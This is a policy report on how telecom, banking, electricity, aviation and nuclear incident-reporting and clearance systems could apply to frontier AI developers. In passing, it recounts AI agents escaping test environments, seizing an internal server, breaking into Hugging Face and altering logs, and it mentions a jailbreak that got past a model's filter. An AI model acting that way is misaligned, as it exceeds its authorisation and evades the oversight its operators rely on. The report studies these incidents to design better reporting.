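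The large banks could afford cleared staff and long studies. They also had an interest in each other's safety, because customers who lose confidence in one bank may withdraw their money from others. A small bank outside the group depended on what the members and the government decided to pass on. Frontier AI has about half a dozen leading companies, so it is much more like the eight banks than like the FS-ISAC.

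The Treasury also holds classified briefings for cleared bank staff. A bank's security chief can learn at one that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack a certain kind of payment software, but she can't take her notes back to the office. Unless the Treasury provides a tear line, a version of the information that she can share, she has to persuade colleagues to check that software without telling them why.

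Banks have some reason to speak openly at such meetings because the Treasury office that handles cybersecurity doesn't examine them. That job belongs mainly to the Federal Reserve and other regulators. One of those regulators is an independent bureau of the Treasury, so the separation is incomplete, but it is clearer than in the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the head of an agency that is investigating developers.

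Treasury officials told GAO that their strong relationships with the sector's coordinating council and ISAC made sharing more effective. They also said it was hard to build close relationships with every firm in the sector.

#### What the Treasury has built for AI

The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026. In 2025 it set up an AI Transformation Office, whose formal job is mostly to manage the department's own use of AI, according to Horizon. The office also ran a series of AI meetings with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators, where banks and technology companies discussed cybersecurity and financial stability. The department's cybersecurity office coordinated a separate AI Executive Oversight Group.

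The Treasury's role grew when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the chief executives of the largest banks the same day, Horizon reports. In June the president put the Treasury in charge of developing what became Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws, and gave it a role in the classified hacking benchmark.

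Bessent could gather the bankers in a day because the Treasury already knew whom to call. The department is well placed to decide which banks need a software fix first, but it has much less experience with the AI models that find the flaws. As of June, Horizon had found little public information about which Treasury offices would lead the new work or how much of it they could handle.

### Electricity

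The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council brings chief executives of utilities and their trade associations together with senior federal officials. It plans for attacks and other disasters that could affect much of the country. After hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015, the council organized a program in which utilities lend each other cybersecurity staff during an emergency. Utilities had already been lending each other repair crews after storms for generations.

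Developers would find this much harder to copy. A utility in Ohio doesn't compete for customers with one in Florida, so its network plans are of little commercial use to the Florida utility. But an Anthropic engineer who spent a week repairing OpenAI's training systems would learn things that would help Anthropic compete with OpenAI.

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) handles the sector's daily exchange of security information. It is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces utilities' reliability rules. A utility that admits a security problem to the E-ISAC is therefore disclosing it to part of the organization that could penalize the utility.

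The E-ISAC follows a code of conduct that separates it from NERC's enforcement staff. It must get a member's explicit consent before disclosing confidential information or revealing who supplied it, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026). Members can post on its portal without their names, or phone its watch team at any hour. The E-ISAC asks them to share early, even if they know little. Sharing with the E-ISAC does not replace the reports that utilities must file under NERC's standards or other rules.

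This arrangement meets the Frontier Model Forum's demand that sharing stay separate from compulsory reporting, within a single organization. CAISI or the NSA could probably do the same for developers with a published rule and separate staff. But developers would need to trust the rule, and utilities have had years to see whether the E-ISAC keeps their information confidential. The enthusiastic quotations from members in the E-ISAC's guide don't show how much members tell it.

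#### From a sensor to an alert

Among electricity programs, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) uses classified intelligence most directly. The Department of Energy and the industry both pay for it, and the E-ISAC manages it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*.

1. **Installation.** The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research center in Washington State, installs monitoring equipment at the utility, as described in NERC's *E-ISAC Expands Key Cybersecurity Program*. The sensor sits at the outer edge of the utility's network, where traffic enters and leaves.
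2. **Collection.** The sensor records that a computer in the billing department contacts the same foreign address at three o'clock every morning. It encrypts the data and sends it to the laboratory. The utility still owns the data.
3. **Comparison.** Analysts first check the address against unclassified sources and find nothing. They then use classified tools, which link it to a foreign intelligence service. The utility's own staff could have stared at the address for a year without learning that.
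4. **Search for a pattern.** The analysts look for the same address in data from other participants and find it at two more utilities.
5. **Warning.** The three utilities receive the address, the times of the connections and advice on what to check. The warning leaves out how the government knows who runs the address. The rest of the sector gets an unclassified alert that doesn't name the utilities.
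6. **Response.** The first utility blocks the address, examines the billing computer and finds malicious software. It sends what it has found to the analysts, who can search for the same software elsewhere. If necessary, the program gives a participant a briefing about its own site, according to the Department of Energy.

The utility's data goes to people cleared to see classified information, so the engineer who blocks the address doesn't need a clearance. In an ordinary classified briefing, someone at the company receives the information but can't share it with the engineer.

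Officials must still decide what a CRISP warning may contain. If blocking an address would expose a sensitive intelligence source, they may have to delay the warning or withhold it. The program is also useful only against threats that leave traces in the traffic it collects. Its original sensors monitored office networks, but attackers who want to cause a blackout need to reach the equipment that controls the flow of power. The Department of Energy (2020) announced a pilot to combine CRISP with sensors built for that equipment.

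#### Who takes part and what it costs

| Date | Participation or cost |
|---|---|
| Early years | More than 26 utilities, according to the Department of Energy |
| Early years | Annual budget of $8 million, mostly paid by participants |
| November 2020 | Plan to extend a pilot of sensors for control equipment to five rural cooperatives |
| June 2022 | 68 participants, out of more than 3,000 eligible electricity, oil and gas companies |
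| 2026 | Still a paid service, open to electricity, oil and gas companies and organizations that support them |

E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* gives the budget. If that budget and the early membership figure are from the same period, the program cost up to about $300,000 a year per utility. That would be a very small expense for a large power company, but it could pay for two or three employees at a small rural cooperative.

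In 2022 only about 2 percent of eligible companies took part. This figure understates the program's reach if the participants were mostly large companies, since a few big utilities serve more people than hundreds of small ones. Small utilities can also use the unclassified alerts without joining. But a company without a sensor can't tell whether its computers are contacting an address that only intelligence agencies recognize as dangerous.

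### What the auditors found

The best evidence on whether such arrangements work comes from GAO's 2023 review. GAO interviewed officials at 14 federal agencies and representatives of seven other bodies, including the E-ISAC and four sector coordinating councils, about what helped and hindered the sharing of threat information.

| Problem | Mentioned by (of 21) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little sharing of classified or sensitive information | 13 | Only transportation companies with cleared staff could attend some briefings |
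| Too little money or staff | 13 | Some operators had 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity specialists |
| Late information | 10 | The FBI issued a notice in March 2022 about attacks on election officials in October 2021 |
| Too little voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | CISA received very few reports through its incident reporting system |
| Information that recipients couldn't act on | 9 | Bulletins were vague and lacked specific signs of an attack |
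| Weak relationships | 8 | The Agriculture Department had no direct contact with many farms and food companies |

Small firms often had nobody with a clearance to send to a briefing, and those that did receive information might have nobody with time to use it. CISA officials said that an operator with little money may sensibly replace old equipment before it spends time on sharing information.

Intelligence reports also normally hide the names of American companies to protect their privacy. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration struggled to get the names of companies that foreign hackers had targeted, so they could not warn those companies. An official responsible for contacting AI developers might likewise read that a foreign service is trying to steal an American company's model weights and not know which company to call.

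The auditors asked open questions and recorded which problems people raised, so their counts don't show how often warnings arrived late or how many attacks earlier warnings would have stopped. Of the 21 organizations, 20 said strong relationships made sharing more effective, but all 14 agencies acknowledged that at least one of the problems remained in their sectors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the briefings prevent attacks. GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director set measures of results for its plans to improve sharing. The office agreed that its plan lacked them but disagreed with the recommendation. GAO's review dates from 2023, so agencies may have fixed some of the problems since then. The Director of National Intelligence was due to examine by June 2024 whether more people in critical infrastructure needed clearances.

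AI developers had similar complaints before they had a comparable system. Mitch and colleagues heard that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with a confusing number of agencies. One industry expert said the government shared too many technical details that companies could find on their own and too few assessments that could guide executives. A list of malicious addresses helps a security team in the short term, whereas an assessment that a foreign intelligence service has made stealing model weights a priority could justify rebuilding a data center.

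The RAND study recommends that one agency handle contact with developers and that both sides first agree on what information would be useful. It suggests that CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than CAISI. The federal guidance of October 2026 named three agencies rather than one. The study also warns that more sharing is not always better, because a security team that gets more reports than it can read may miss the important one.

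### What frontier AI shares with these sectors

| Condition | Telecommunications, finance and electricity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Thousands, including some very large ones | About half a dozen leaders |
| Rivalry | Strong among telephone companies and banks, weaker among utilities | Very strong |
| Foreign staff | Companies can usually give the few cleared jobs to citizens | Many of the people who understand the models are foreign nationals |
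| Regulator | At least one in each sector | None dedicated to AI |
| Usual source of an incident | Attackers, accidents and weather | Attackers, or the product itself |

AI is easier to organize because it has few companies. The leading developers could all send someone to one small office, and they can all afford a security team. But their agents harm a much larger number of organizations. A center for developers would not have included Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police or the State Department, so its staff would also need a way to reach outsiders quickly.

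Rivals can cooperate, as the eight banks did, but banks have more to lose from a competitor's failure than AI developers do. If a breach at OpenAI drives customers to Anthropic, Anthropic gains, at least until the public or Congress loses patience with the whole industry. Developers are therefore more likely to share information about thieves and spies, who threaten all of them, than about their own mistakes.

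Foreign staff complicate the sharing of even unclassified information. American companies with operations abroad told auditors through their coordinating council that they could not always get sensitive but unclassified material marked "For Official Use Only". Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so an AI developer's cleared security chief might be unable to discuss a classified threat with the foreign researcher who designed the model. Electric utilities rarely face this problem, because an engineer can block a malicious address without knowing any classified information.

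Companies may hide problems from a regulator that can fine them. But having a known regulator can also help sharing, because a utility knows which part of NERC enforces the rules and can check that the E-ISAC stays separate from it. An AI developer faces several possible enforcers, so a promise that "the regulator" will not see a report gives it little assurance.

The largest difference is that AI products can cause the incident. The government may know a good deal about a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a power company, but little about a developer's runaway agent. OpenAI would not have learned from classified briefings that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Cleared staff and secret intelligence are useful mainly against espionage, theft and foreign companies distilling models.

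CRISP could be adapted to detect distillation. Developers could send a national laboratory the network addresses and payment details of accounts they suspect, but not the users' conversations. Analysts could compare these with classified intelligence and return a list of accounts to investigate. They might also notice that a group Anthropic had banned was opening accounts at OpenAI, and could warn OpenAI without showing either company the other's customers.

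Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than money. Even if the program cost $8 million a year, as CRISP once did, six developers would pay about $1.3 million each. But the program would send innocent customers' details to a government laboratory, and a developer might close an account based on evidence that neither it nor the customer could see. Before joining, developers would need limits on how long the laboratory could keep the data and what else the government could do with it, and a way for customers to challenge a mistaken match.

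## Aviation and nuclear power: protecting those who report

Telephone companies, banks and utilities mostly warn the government about attackers. Pilots and reactor operators also have to report their own mistakes, which is closer to what governments want from AI developers. American aviation and nuclear power each built their present reporting system after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented.

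In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

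Something similar happened in nuclear power. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning went out. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, made the same error, and about half the core melted.

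AI developers repeated the pattern in 2026, when no early warning from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

### One report's path through NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports because it recognized that its own power to punish would discourage people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and offers immunity.

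Suppose a captain lands in Los Angeles in heavy rain and starts to turn onto a closed strip of pavement because she can hardly see the painted X that marks it. She stops in time, and that evening she describes the mistake on NASA's online form. Her name and contact details go in a separate section called the identification strip.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. Her report describes neither a crime nor an accident. If the analysts found evidence of a crime, they would send the report to the Justice Department and the FAA with her name still on it. They would send a report of an accident to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

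If the hazard needs attention, the analysts remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix it, though NASA cannot order a repair. In 2023, NASA sent a notice about markings at the Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would enlarge the X marking and move it closer to the runway edge.

An analyst may also phone the captain to clear up a detail, which would be impossible if she had reported anonymously. The analysts combine her account with any others of the same event, classify it and remove everything that could identify her. NASA then returns the identification strip to her and destroys the original report. A version without names goes into a public database, where another airline's training department can find it.

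NASA screens every report but chooses which ones to analyze in full. In an older InvestigateWest article, the reporting system's director said that only 20 percent were fully analyzed and that funding had been flat since 1997.

NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. The number fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and was back up to 106,087 in 2023. A low count therefore does not necessarily mean that flying has become safer. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports describe something minor or already known, so NASA needs people who can identify the few important ones.

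### The ten-day rule and the limits of immunity

The captain gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA has promised not to seek her report from NASA, and a regulation bars it from using the report to punish her. Second, she gets some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, such as from a controller who saw her plane stop in the wrong place. The FAA can then still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets all the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

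- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof. She has a reason to report promptly even if she thinks nobody noticed, because the ten-day deadline may have passed by the time the FAA contacts her. The conditions also keep the immunity narrow, so a pilot who deliberately ignores a rule can't escape punishment by filing a report.

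Someone deciding whether to report can read these conditions first. AI developers have nothing as definite. They have only the Super Intelligence Force's November 2026 recommendation that federal agencies be lenient after certain cyber incidents.

The FAA also supports reporting programs inside companies. Its *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) encourages employees of airlines and repair shops to report possible precursors to accidents. Air traffic controllers have a similar program. According to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), controllers filed far more reports after it began, and ASRS officials found the reports more candid and detailed. This is fairly direct evidence that people report more when they have a channel designed to protect them, although publicity for the new program may also explain some of the increase.

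### Accident notices and the NTSB

Accidents follow a different, compulsory procedure. An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available", under eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988). The same duty covers certain serious incidents even if nobody was hurt, including an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, a landing on a taxiway, and damage of more than $25,000 to someone else's property.

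An airline employee can check an event against this list in a few minutes without knowing the cause. The first notice needs only basic facts, such as where the aircraft is, how many people are hurt and the extent of the damage "so far as is known". The operator must also preserve the wreckage and all records. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after an incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

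The NTSB then looks for the cause. It can demand evidence, but it cannot write safety rules or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules. In 1974 Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, because the department's own decisions can contribute to an accident. The manufacturer and the airline usually lend experts to an investigation, but the NTSB writes the findings and decides which records it needs. OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face breach.

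Federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, according to the text published by GovInfo. The NTSB can therefore state its conclusion about the cause of an accident without deciding who will pay. Victims can still sue, and courts can admit factual material that investigators collected.

This division of work suits the events of 2026 quite well. The table applies it to the stages of the Hugging Face breach.

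| Stage | Nearest equivalent in aviation | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: staff see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | A pilot's mistake that hurts nobody | A confidential report and perhaps an anonymized alert to other developers |
| July 5–6: staff find that agents have taken over an internal server | A listed serious incident | An immediate notice, with records preserved |
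| July 11–13: agents break into Hugging Face | An accident | An independent investigation |

### Nuclear power's two channels

Nuclear plants report to a government regulator and, separately, to an organization that they created themselves.

For more than two decades, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required nuclear plant operators to telephone its operations center within hours of certain events.

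| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its license requires, or safety systems stop a running reactor |
| 8 hours | Inspectors find a badly degraded safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written report on the event, its cause and the repairs |

These rules also cover precursors. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes a 2024 notice that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material from escaping after a meltdown, was out of action. The utility had to tell the NRC even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was likely.

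The NRC publishes event notices, and it can fine an operator or close a plant. Operators therefore tend to report what the rules require and have their lawyers check the wording.

The second channel is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities visits each plant to watch operators at work, inspect equipment and interview staff. INPO then gives the company a confidential report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. It also passes warnings from one plant to the others, a service the industry lacked in 1977.

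INPO has given the NRC some of its event reports on the condition that the agency not publish them. An advocacy group sued for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. An AI developer that volunteers an account of a near-miss would want to know as clearly whether a journalist could obtain it.

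### Why operators accept peer review

Nuclear companies accept inspections by their peers partly because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", since another meltdown could turn the public against every plant. The law also requires every reactor operator in the country to help pay if an accident's damage to outsiders exceeds the plant's liability insurance, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

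Most operators also buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. The insurer has required members to belong to INPO and has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums. A chief executive who ignores a poor rating is therefore likely to pay more for insurance, and colleagues are likely to know the reason.

Peer pressure has sometimes failed without the regulator's backing. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its management to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The company took the problem seriously only once it was losing money every day. INPO then told the owner's board how badly management had performed, and the top executives soon left.

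AI developers don't pay for each other's accidents. If they jointly owned an insurer that paid for harm by their agents, each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' test environments. The insurer would struggle to set premiums, because it would have only a few years of incidents to learn from and the worst losses may be unlike any so far.

### Whether reporting made flying and nuclear power safer

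Both industries became much safer. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American airline had a crash that killed dozens of people. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000.

It is much harder to say how much of this came from reporting. After the TWA crash, regulators also ordered alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so that one accident led to two remedies. After Three Mile Island, the NRC placed at least two of its inspectors at every plant, according to Ortega. Utilities also lose money when a reactor stops, so they would have tried to prevent shutdowns anyway. Because every American reactor operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare its members with similar plants outside it.

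The agencies admit this difficulty. NASA calls the accidents its system has prevented "unknowable". In the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy writes that the board's full impact can be hard to quantify because it measures success by what does not happen. According to the report, recipients have implemented 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. That is a good record of persuasion, but it doesn't measure how many lives the changes saved.

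The smaller examples are more convincing. In 2023 ASRS reported that two official charts showed different directions for circling near the same radio beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. Reports to ASRS also helped produce the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. Engineers can't fix a hazard that nobody has told them about, so good reporting is probably necessary for safety even if its share of the improvement is unclear.

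### When the warnings didn't work

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down in response to a false signal from a single sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed.

On October 28, 2018, the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air plane in Indonesia. The crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot, but their written report left out some of the most alarming symptoms. The next morning the same fault brought the plane down with a different crew, killing 189 people. As in the TWA case, the warning did not reach the next crew, but this time both crews worked for the same airline.

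Some American pilots then used ASRS to complain about the missing information in the manual. NASA had no power to ground the plane, and the FAA did not ground it. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

A reporting system for pilots could not have revealed the flaw before the first flights, because pilots did not know the software existed, and the people who did worked at Boeing. An AI developer can even more easily keep such knowledge to itself, because it often designs, tests and runs the model.

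In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The right agency already had the relevant information. Between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters came too close to each other 15,214 times near the airport, including 85 serious cases, according to Gizmodo and Flying.

An NTSB investigator testified that the FAA had mostly reviewed these events one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that "the pattern was missed," the Washington Examiner reported. She also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad. The FAA also failed to act on warnings from local controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

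Controllers had a protected reporting program by then, so an agency headquarters' promise to protect people who report evidently does not always outweigh pressure from a supervisor. The case also shows a risk in having developers file hundreds of incident reports. An office that checks each report only against the legal definition of an incident could miss that several developers' agents are escaping test environments in the same way.

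In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC inspectors and INPO's visiting teams had both missed the damage for several years, and the company had given the NRC false information about its inspections. A second oversight channel adds little protection if both channels rely on what an untruthful company tells them.

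### The 2025 proposal for an AI incident regime

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, modeled a proposed compulsory AI regime on those in aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biology. The proposal covers only the most serious threats, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control of an AI system.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a national security case, a structured argument that the model does not pose national security threats. Each claim would need evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity training attack the electricity grid. It might support this with an experiment comparing people who used the model with people who did not.

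Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. If the developer later finds the model coaching someone through an attack on a substation, the claim has failed and the developer must report it, even if the attack didn't succeed. This is meant to let staff compare an event with claims they have already written, rather than estimate whether it "could plausibly" lead to a disaster.

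The developer would have 24 hours after discovering an incident to tell a government agency what happened, what the effects were and what it had done so far, using an emergency phone line or a short form. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. It could then investigate the root cause, with access to the model, the logs and the security case, and order every relevant developer to make changes.

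In Ortega's hypothetical example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. Six hours after finding out, the developer reports this to the agency, which warns the grid operator. Twenty days later, once the danger has passed, investigators discover that a new jailbreak got past the model's filter. They turn the jailbreak into a test that all developers must run before future releases. This last step is the most valuable because a weakness found at one company leads to changes at the others.

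Ortega acknowledges most of the proposal's weaknesses. A developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, so the agency might have to review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. It is also unclear how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The proposal covers models after public release, so it would probably have missed the prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

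A bigger problem is that the same agency would receive the notice, investigate the developer and impose the changes. The NRC works in roughly this way, but in aviation the NTSB and the FAA divide these jobs, and NASA receives reports of minor mistakes. Ortega's regime has no equivalent of NASA's channel, so it would probably produce timely notices of serious events but few admissions of minor mistakes.

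*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which has two co-authors from GovAI, proposes a reporting scheme that would give developers more reason to volunteer information. Reportable events would include near-misses. Safety information would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts, while commercially sensitive details of training would go only to government. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive them. In later work, GovAI also argues for independent investigation, which exchanging reports alone would not provide.

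Near-miss reports are most useful when they arrive early, but early reports are often wrong. An engineer may first blame an incident on a network fault and learn a week later that an AI agent caused it deliberately. If a regulator can treat the first account as a false statement, the company will wait to report until it is sure. A sensible rule would let developers correct an honest early report without penalty but punish them for concealing or inventing facts.

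### How well the models fit AI

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because she is one of many thousands. That would not work for half a dozen AI developers. Anyone who read that an unreleased model had filed visa applications could narrow the source to a few companies, and a technical detail might identify which one. A company-level system for AI would have to resemble INPO, where reviewers know which plant they are discussing and rules limit what they can do with the information.

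Confidential reports from individuals could still work. The engineer who notices agents exchanging messages resembles a pilot more than her company resembles an airline, because like a pilot she knows about the mistake first and may have helped cause it. But she has no government license, so officials can't encourage her to report by promising not to suspend it. Her main risks are losing her job and being held liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she would need legal protection against both, even when she reports her own mistake. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, but it protects them as whistleblowers, and most useful near-miss reports don't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

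An AI reporting system would also need an agency to receive reports, as NASA does in aviation. CAISI is the closest American candidate because it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. But its independence from the White House is in doubt, and a developer's engineer might reasonably wonder where her report would go. To be trusted, the recipient would need a legal ban on passing names to enforcement agencies, with published exceptions like those for crimes and accidents in aviation.

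People in AI also agree less than those in aviation and nuclear power on what counts as a failure. A pilot knows which altitude the controller assigned her, and a reactor operator knows which pumps must work. Under the October 2026 federal guidance, AI developers are instead asked to judge whether an agent's uninstructed action was "significant". National security cases would make the standard clearer within one company, but two companies could write different claims in their cases and therefore report different events.

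The NTSB's list suggests a simpler start. Officials could require a notice whenever an agent does one of a few observable things outside its instructions:

- uses access keys that nobody gave it;
- reaches a network that its operator meant to block;
- alters its own logs;
- submits a form to a live government website.

Staff could recognize the events on the list without judging the model's intentions or the chance of a catastrophe. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so officials would have to update it often and keep a voluntary channel for reporting everything else.

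Finally, an AI incident report can be dangerous to publish. NASA can put a pilot's account of a faded taxiway marking in a public database because few people could do harm with it. But a detailed account of a jailbreak, or of how an agent escaped a test environment, could help someone repeat it. Kolt and colleagues list the ability to protect sensitive information first among the qualities a government recipient needs. The recipient could keep the full report in a secure system, send other developers enough detail to test their own models, and publish only the type of failure and the remedy.

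## Security clearances for developers' technical staff

Developers use incident reports to give information to the government. Security clearances help the government share information with developers, because officials can tell a cleared engineer things they can't tell her uncleared colleagues. A developer that wants cleared staff during an incident has to start the clearance process months in advance.

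### How an engineer gets a clearance

An engineer who leads incident response at an AI developer can't apply for a Secret clearance on her own. A federal agency has to sponsor her, either directly or through a company with a classified contract, and the sponsor has to show that her work requires classified information. For contractors, the contract usually establishes that need. The Department of War uses Form DD-254 to justify a company's need for access, according to ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Study*. A developer that only wants information about threats has no such contract, so it must first find an agency willing to sponsor its staff for another reason.

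A developer's employee must be a US citizen to get a security clearance. Agencies can give a foreign national a limited access authorization, but it covers only the specific information a task requires, and nothing above Secret. The government reserves these authorizations for people with rare skills that it urgently needs.

The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, checks her answers against official records. Investigators also interview people who know her, such as relatives, former employers and neighbors, especially for higher clearances. The government pays the cost, which is more than $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

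Adjudicators weigh the results of an applicant's background investigation against national guidelines to decide whether the applicant is eligible. Agencies apply these guidelines differently. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago. This difference could matter a good deal for engineers in San Francisco, who can buy marijuana legally under state law but still have to explain it to a federal investigator. Researchers with relatives or co-authors in China would also have to explain those ties at length.

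An employee who is granted a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life. For access to compartmented intelligence, she signs a second agreement that requires her to show the government anything she writes that might draw on that intelligence before she publishes it.

People who hold clearances remain under continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble and alert security officials when they find any. This has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new classified project, and companies complain that they can't find out how long a case will take. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*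 that DCSA is gathering more information on how officials handle alerts.

Finally, the engineer needs an approved place to read classified information. Compartmented intelligence has to stay in an approved room, where phones aren't allowed, and classified messages can travel only on approved networks. If her company has neither, she must go to a government office. An intelligence officer who learns something urgent at night can call and ask her to come in, but can't explain why over the phone.

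Even experienced contractors find these rules hard to follow. *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026) reports that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 reviews of contractors in fiscal year 2025 and recorded 815 violations. Nearly 60 percent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system. A software company would probably make this mistake first, since its engineers discuss their work in shared documents and chat channels.

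### When the company needs a clearance too

A developer needs a facility clearance to keep classified documents on its premises or take on a classified contract, but not to send a cleared engineer to a briefing at an agency's office. To get the clearance, the developer must have a government sponsor, and its top managers generally need clearances of their own.

Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence to see whether a foreign shareholder, lender or director could gain access to secrets or interfere with classified work. Foreign money doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If the stake is small, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the company, officials may insist that cleared Americans exercise the owner's voting rights.

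Frontier developers have raised a lot of money abroad. For instance, the Japanese company SoftBank has invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. These investments probably wouldn't prevent a clearance, because neither investor controls the company it funds, but officials would still have to review them.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, collected data from 105 organizations in 2025 and found that resolving foreign-ownership problems can routinely take more than 40 weeks. That is longer than an average Top Secret clearance takes. MITRE blamed many of the delays in the system on officials applying existing rules inconsistently, which suggests that the government could reduce these delays without a new law.

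The Department of War is also about to start periodically reviewing foreign ownership at contractors whose contracts exceed $5 million, and reassessing it whenever a company reports a relevant change. Developers that keep raising money could be reassessed often.

### How long it takes

DCSA's latest figures for industry applicants cover the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). ClearanceJobs reports that they are averages of all cases.

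| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

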